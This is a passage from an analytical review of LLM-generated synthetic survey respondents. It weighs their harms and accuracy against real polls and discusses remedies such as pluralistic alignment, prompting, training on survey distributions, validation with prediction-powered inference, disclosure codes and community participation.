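Experiments broadly support this. *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) found that models trained on earlier models' output lose the rarest content first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) found that keeping the original human data in the training set prevented the collapse. However, the calculation assumes that human writing stays the same. If writing assistants lead people to express the minority view less often, $h$ also falls, and fresh human text offers less protection.

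Some of this contamination already exists. Deas and colleagues found apparently machine-written imitations of African American Language in C4. There is no comparable measurement of how synthetic survey answers affect later models. Survey data is a tiny part of what models learn from, so text from writing assistants is probably a bigger concern.

A similar loop could occur in politics. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies election campaigns, told Karpas that politicians who learn about public opinion from AI may reflect an artificial version of it back to the public. This is plausible because politicians influence which issues people think about.

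Researchers have shown that synthetic answers enter polls and have demonstrated the resulting errors in tests. Lasting damage to a group through later models or political debate is speculative.

### The case against calling this harm

A sceptic can accept nearly every measurement in this field and still deny that it reveals much harm. A Wasserstein distance between a model's answers and those of Egyptians shows only how far the two distributions differ, and most of the answers behind it were produced for a research paper that few Egyptians will read. Researchers have measured thousands of such gaps but have seldom asked the people portrayed whether they were hurt. Wang, Bai and colleagues make the same criticism of research on stereotypes, and they found very little change in belief when they looked for it.

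*Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) argues that epistemic harms, which wrong people in their standing as knowers, matter morally even when those people are "unharmed in other ways". This answers sceptics who think that only lost money or hurt feelings count, but it doesn't settle whether a particular synthetic survey treated anybody unjustly.

There is little evidence of harm from decisions based on a model's misrepresentation of a group, partly because few studies have looked for it. Researchers can easily compare a model's answers with an existing survey, but tracing how a decision affects people is slow and needs the cooperation of companies and campaigns that don't want to publicise their errors. The lack of evidence is therefore only weak reassurance, though it doesn't show that the harm is widespread either.

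The sceptic's strongest argument is that real polls miss people too. Only about 0.5% to 2% of Americans whom pollsters call or text complete an interview, according to Verasight, and those who do may differ from those who don't. Stromer-Galley says that human focus groups never captured public opinion perfectly. While testing the model, an interviewer in *'Simulacrum of Stories'* realised that her own habit of recruiting through social media also left out people with little presence online.

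Synthetic polls may be only modestly less accurate than real ones at predicting how a whole electorate will vote. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared them in 14 races. Synthetic data missed the margin between the parties by 8.3 points and polling averages missed it by 6.4, on a measure that gives extra weight to large errors. Fourteen races are too few to settle the question, but even Verasight, which sells human surveys, found large errors in real polls.

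A synthetic survey doesn't always replace a real poll. Warner recalls working on a British climate plan for which officials had no survey data on many questions and no time to collect any. Under Feinberg's definition of harm, a synthetic survey that was off by 10 points on rural residents' views wouldn't have harmed them if it was more accurate than the guesses of people in London.

Comparing national accuracy misses most of what worries critics, though, because errors for different groups can cancel out, as they did in Verasight's earlier test. The failures of real polls also carry over to simulations, because developers build many synthetic respondents from surveys, census records or interview transcripts. People missing from that material are likely to be missing from the simulation too.

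Pollsters can also correct a real poll in a way that researchers can't correct a simulation. A pollster who finds too few young Black men in a sample can recruit more of them and may hear answers they didn't expect, whereas a researcher who generates more synthetic young Black men only gets more guesses from the same model.

Whether a synthetic survey leaves a group worse off therefore depends on what it replaces. Researchers could test this by giving officials a realistic decision about a minority and randomly assigning them a synthetic estimate, a small real poll or no data. Comparing their choices with those of officials who saw a large, accurate survey would show whether the synthetic estimate harmed the group more than having no data.

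## What would reduce the harm?

Most proposed remedies are meant to bring a model's answers closer to a population's. That would help an official who can otherwise only guess what rural residents think, but it may be the wrong aim for a chatbot that gives advice. Developers therefore have to decide what they want from a model before choosing a remedy.

### What should a model aim at?

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three standards that a model could meet when people disagree:

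- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as a chosen population gives it.
- **Overton pluralism** means presenting every reasonable answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of political ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- **Steerable pluralism** means taking on a named perspective on request and representing it faithfully.

In the survey that Agarwal and colleagues used, 53% of Indians said military rule would be a somewhat or very good way to govern. A chatbot that matched this distribution would support military rule in about 53% of conversations about it, so each user would hear one view, picked by chance. An Overton chatbot would give every user the main arguments on both sides, which is more useful to a student trying to understand the debate. A steerable one would argue for whichever side the user named. A silicon sample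 needs both steering and matching, because the model has to take on each group's perspective and show how the group's members differ.

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge problems with all three. To match a distribution, a developer has to choose a population, and it isn't clear which one a general chatbot such as ChatGPT should represent. A model that matches a distribution also repeats common opinions often, even harmful ones. Overton pluralism avoids choosing a population, but somebody still has to decide which answers are reasonable. One of Sorensen and colleagues' tests is whether a significant share of people agree, and a widespread prejudice could pass that test unless the developer excluded it. Listing views side by side can also make a fringe opinion look as well supported as a common one. Steering a model to a broad label such as "Muslim" can hide differences within the group.

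Developers can train for these standards. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method for training a single small model to give several defensible views. An earlier system combined several models to do this. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that all three standards account too little for how people form and contest their values. Drawing on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, it argues that power and social position shape a population's opinions. If tenants are afraid to criticise their landlords in a survey, a model that matches the survey will leave out that criticism too.

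### Why can't one default answer suit everyone?

A default answer can't match two groups that disagree, and the OpinionQA score shows how costly the disagreement is. Let $d$ be the distance on which the score is based, so that the score is $1-d$. The distance between groups $G$ and $H$ can't be greater than the distance from $G$ to the model's answer $m$ plus the distance from $m$ to $H$:

$$d(G,m) + d(m,H) \ge d(G,H)$$

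The model's average score with the two groups therefore can't exceed $1 - d(G,H)/2$. If 80% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans support a policy, the distance between the parties is 0.6, so no default can average more than 0.7.

| Support in the default answer | Score with Democrats | Score with Republicans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

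The average is the same whether the model copies one party or gives answers halfway between the two, so it can't show which default is fairest. Weighting the average by party size disadvantages the smaller party. If 55% of people in the two parties are Democrats, copying the Democrats scores 0.73 and the halfway answer scores 0.70, so a developer who maximised the weighted average would make the model copy the larger party exactly.

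Santurkar and colleagues described OpinionQA as a probe for finding misrepresentation, and "not as a benchmark that should be indiscriminately optimized". Three years later, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* listed it among the widely used benchmarks for distributional alignment. A popular benchmark gives developers a reason to optimise for it, though wide use alone doesn't show that they do. They could raise a model's score by training it to memorise published polls or to spread its answers more evenly, without making it better at predicting any group's answers to new questions.

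### What are the costs of accuracy?

A model that represented a group perfectly would also reproduce the group's prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues give racist views as an example of opinions that a model perhaps shouldn't match. Whether a model should match such views depends on how it is used. A charity testing an anti-racism campaign needs synthetic respondents with realistic prejudices, or it will overestimate how well the campaign works. But a chatbot advising a landlord about tenants should not offer those prejudices as guidance.

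Accurate simulation can also help people manipulate the group. Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, warns that people could use simulated opinions for political or commercial manipulation. A campaign could try thousands of frightening messages on synthetic pensioners and send real pensioners only the most effective one. This would work better as simulations became more accurate. Wang and colleagues cite a related argument by Geddes that once it is easy to predict how individuals vote, letting them decide for themselves will seem like a growing burden.

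Making a simulation more accurate also doesn't mean that the people it simulates have consented. *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) of the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) commits researchers to respecting people's freedom to refuse a survey or any question in it. A religious community that has refused to take part in a study has no such protection against a simulation of its members, and a more accurate simulation would override its refusal more completely.

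### Can better prompts fix the answers?

Prompts are the easiest thing to change. Wang and colleagues often reduced the misportrayal of Black personas by using names instead of racial labels, with exceptions such as Black men on Llama 2. But names can't help some of the groups that most need a remedy. The models consistently misportrayed non-binary people and people with impaired vision, and a name can't identify someone as either.

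Raising the temperature did not restore enough variety to the models' answers in tests by Wang and colleagues or by Özkan, who used data on 2,414 people from the World Values Survey in Turkey. At temperatures from 0.3 to 1.3, the standard deviation of the models' answers stayed at about half that of the real people's answers. Özkan argues that temperature varies what one persona might say, while the missing variety is between personas.

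Özkan got better results by asking the model what share of the population would choose each option than by asking many personas for one answer each. This raised the fidelity score by about 7 to 10 points out of 100 in three model families (GLM, Qwen and Gemma), meaning that 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the answers were on the wrong option. But it overcorrected the spread, raising the models' standard deviations from 0.40–0.56 times the real figure to 1.26–1.37 times, so the simulated answers were now too divided rather than too alike. An adjustment that narrowed the spread without moving the average brought the ratio down to 1.11 and added 2.1 points to the score. On a new question, though, a researcher would have to estimate how much to narrow the spread.

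This remedy is much weaker for groups within the population. Özkan's estimates for subgroups were no more accurate than national figures that the model could have recalled. When he changed a relevant detail in the prompt, the average opinion moved by 1.13 points on a ten-point scale, but an irrelevant change moved it by 1.49. A difference between two groups' estimates could therefore be a reaction to the wording. The national results may also reflect recall. The model's estimate for a past Turkish election was only 5.1 points from the official result, but that result was well known before the model's training ended.

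Evidence on longer persona descriptions is mixed. Adding backstories lowered Özkan's fidelity score by 10 to 11 points and further narrowed the spread of answers. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), an AAPOR task force report, cites more favourable results. Moon and colleagues matched human answers more closely by using model-written backstories, and Park and colleagues did better with transcripts of real interviews than with short demographic profiles. Interviews are the more convincing remedy because they add evidence about real people, which an invented life story may not.

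### Does training on survey answers help?

In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues knew of no training method designed to make a model's answers match the distribution of answers in a population. Da Silva and colleagues describe two such methods from 2025. Cao and colleagues train models on the distribution of answers in each country, and Suh and colleagues train them on the distributions for demographic and ideological groups. Skobelev and colleagues found with four small models that such training can work well against flattening.

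Other kinds of training can correct a model's average for a country while leaving the differences within that country as wrong as before. Da Silva and colleagues tested this with CultureLLM, an existing method that trains a model on survey questions, paraphrases of them and answers typical of one culture. They made German and Mexican versions of six freely downloadable models. For the Mexican versions they rebuilt the training data, because the original Spanish-language set combined Mexicans and Argentinians. They tested the models on the four questions from their main study, none of which had been in the training data.

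With Mexican training, the models' average answer for Mexico moved 0.038 closer to the survey's, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their population fidelity score for Mexico, which also accounts for differences between groups, fell by 0.010. The score for a single comparison could vary by about 0.11 between runs, so this drop is too small to show that training did harm, but there is no sign of an improvement to match the better average.

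The training also made the amount of difference between groups less realistic. The median adaptability score, where 1 means the groups differ as much as they do in the survey, fell from 0.616 to 0.421 in Mexico and from 0.754 to 0.496 in Germany. The score falls when the model produces either too much difference or too little, so it doesn't show which error grew. CultureLLM takes its target answers from national totals, so it teaches the model how Mexicans answer overall but not how older and younger Mexicans differ. A Mexican ministry that checked only the national average would think the new model was better, and would miss that it had become less accurate about the size of the differences between the groups the ministry serves.

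Results varied a good deal between models. German training raised Gemma 4 31B's fidelity score on happiness by 0.371 but slightly lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's, so developers can't assume that a method that helped one model will help another.

Training on whole distributions of survey answers may avoid some of this. Da Silva and colleagues tried the methods of Cao and Suh on one small Qwen model. The version trained on national distributions reproduced the differences between groups better than the CultureLLM versions did. The version trained on group distributions still showed differences between the wrong groups. The training data differed too much for a fair comparison of the methods, and a larger model might do better. All such training requires a survey of the people concerned, so it is least useful for groups that pollsters have missed.

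### How much checking is enough?

Before relying on synthetic respondents, an organisation can compare their answers with those of real people. Rothschild and colleagues recommend doing this before generating answers on a large scale. They also recommend including at least some people in any study that replaces humans with synthetic respondents. They consider such replacement the riskiest of the main uses of AI in surveys. Having a model fill in a questionnaire to find broken instructions is much safer, because people still supply the opinions. Wang and colleagues object less to using synthetic respondents in a pilot study than to using them to replace people.

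The check has to cover each group separately, which is expensive. Measuring a group's support for a policy to within about 5 points takes around 385 randomly chosen members, and to within 10 points about 100. Checking 12 groups to within 5 points would take some 4,600 interviews, which is itself a large survey. A hundred people per group would still catch many of the worst errors, such as those of 15 points or more that researchers have found. But Rothschild and colleagues warn that good performance on one task may not carry over to another task or to an updated model. They also suspect that models are least accurate for the populations that are most expensive to reach, which are the ones clients have the most reason not to interview.

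Researchers can use real answers to correct the synthetic ones as well as to check them. Suppose they interview $n$ members of a group and average the answers to get $\bar y$. The model's average prediction for those same people is $\bar f_n$, and its average for a much larger set of personas from the group is $\bar f_N$. A corrected estimate is

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda\,(\bar f_N - \bar f_n)$$

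where $\lambda$ sets how much weight the model gets. If 45% of the people interviewed support a policy, the model predicted 58% for them and 60% for the larger set, and $\lambda$ is 1, the estimate is 47%. The model was 13 points too high for the people interviewed, but that error drops out because it affects both of the model's averages. Prediction-powered inference, which Rothschild and colleagues mention, is a family of methods based on this idea.

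The gain in precision depends on how well the model predicts individuals. With the best choice of $\lambda$ and a very large number of personas, $n$ interviews give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ interviews without personas, where $\rho$ is the correlation between people's answers and the model's predictions for them. The digital twins that Peng and colleagues built had an average correlation of about 0.2 with the people they copied, which would make 100 interviews as precise as about 104. A correlation of 0.7 would make them as precise as 196. The correction protects a group from a wrong average, but at a correlation of 0.2, almost all the information would still come from the people interviewed.

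The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, has designed a standard test. *The Digital Twin Evaluation Framework* uses answers from the project's Global Dialogues, in which thousands of people around the world discussed AI. The model receives a group's demographic profile and its real answers to some questions, then predicts the distribution of the group's answers to another question. For instance, the model might be told what young urban American women think about emotional bonds with pets and fictional characters, then predict what they think about bonds with chatbots. The project scores the model on accuracy, whether it uses new information about a group well, and whether it does equally well for different populations.

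This is more useful than a single accuracy figure, such as the 96% that Electric Twin advertises, because it compares populations. But the model gets real answers from the group, which a user simulating an unsurveyed group wouldn't have. It also outputs percentages, so a good score doesn't guarantee believable individual respondents. The project's account describes a pilot and gives no results. eWEEK points out that there is no agreed standard for "representative enough", and that the framework doesn't settle whether governments should use synthetic opinion at all.

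### What do disclosure rules require?

Polling bodies have focused on making sure readers know whether data came from people or AI. AAPOR amended its code in June 2026 to define respondents as humans, and members may no longer call AI-generated data a "poll" or "survey". They must explain how they generated any synthetic answers, report the number of human responses, and describe how people checked the AI's work, or state that this is unknown.

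The rule about names could matter more than the technical details. Heartland Forward disclosed its simulation but called the result a poll, and Axios at first reported it as public opinion. A journalist who skips the methods section would be less likely to make that mistake with a document titled "simulation". The rule on human responses would show readers that only 373 of the 487 respondents in the Public Sentiment Institute's mixed sample were people.

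The ICC/ESOMAR (2025) code, which the International Chamber of Commerce publishes with the research association ESOMAR, has a wider reach because over 60 associations in more than 50 countries recognize it. Researchers must tell clients when they use synthetic data or personas and how far humans oversee the work. For published findings, they have to disclose AI or synthetic data only if it played "a significant role", which leaves them some discretion. They must also be open about known, potential or suspected biases, and the published evidence on race and education gives firms that sell synthetic respondents reason to suspect some.

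Neither code requires testing accuracy for each group. AAPOR members must disclose how many people a subgroup estimate is based on, but only if someone asks, and then within 30 days. Disclosure can stop readers from mistaking a simulation for a survey, but it doesn't fix misportrayal or flattening in the answers. It also does little for people whom a campaign simulates in private, because the campaign is the client and already knows the answers are simulated.

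### When should a researcher leave a group out?

In *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling's future?*, Pew Research Center vice president Courtney Kennedy says that Pew interviews only real people for its published work and tests AI estimates only to learn about them. She accepts that AI may come to imitate people's answers more accurately, but says that asking people is the point of polling. Pew recruits by post from a list of home addresses and lets people answer by phone, because some groups are reluctant to take surveys online. This directly addresses the problem of hard-to-reach groups, but many organisations can't afford it.

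A less drastic policy is to simulate only the groups for which the model has passed a check and print "no estimate" for the rest. Statistical agencies already withhold figures based on too few people. The policy would prevent false figures about the omitted groups. It differs from the uneven refusals of current models because the researcher sets the rule in advance and readers can see which groups are missing. But those groups are still unrepresented, and a hurried client may plan around the groups that have numbers. The policy works best if the money saved by simulating some groups funds interviews with the others.

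### What could the people represented do?

Members of a group could help decide whether and how a model portrays them. eWEEK argues that communities must be able to see, contest and correct their representation, and that simulations should never replace consultations required by law. An agency could show a panel of Malay Singaporeans its Malay personas' answers, let the panel reject caricatures and add missing views, and publish the panel's objections alongside the results. This would address the complaint that nobody asked the group, which more accurate personas can't do.

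Participation can also start earlier, with the data. *LIVS* (2025) describes a model that generates images of public spaces. It was tuned on the preferences of community members, who compared pictures on several criteria. About half of their comparisons came out neutral, which the paper attributes to persistent tensions over what such spaces should be like. Recording only the winning pictures would have hidden that disagreement. The paper concludes that no single tuned model can resolve every local conflict.

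Choosing the participants raises the problem that Engelmann and Susser described, because a group's more powerful members may get their own account of the group accepted as everyone's. A panel that included dissenters, younger people and poorer people would reduce that risk. Twenty people can recognise a caricature of their community, but it takes a survey to establish whether 45% or 60% of its members support a policy.
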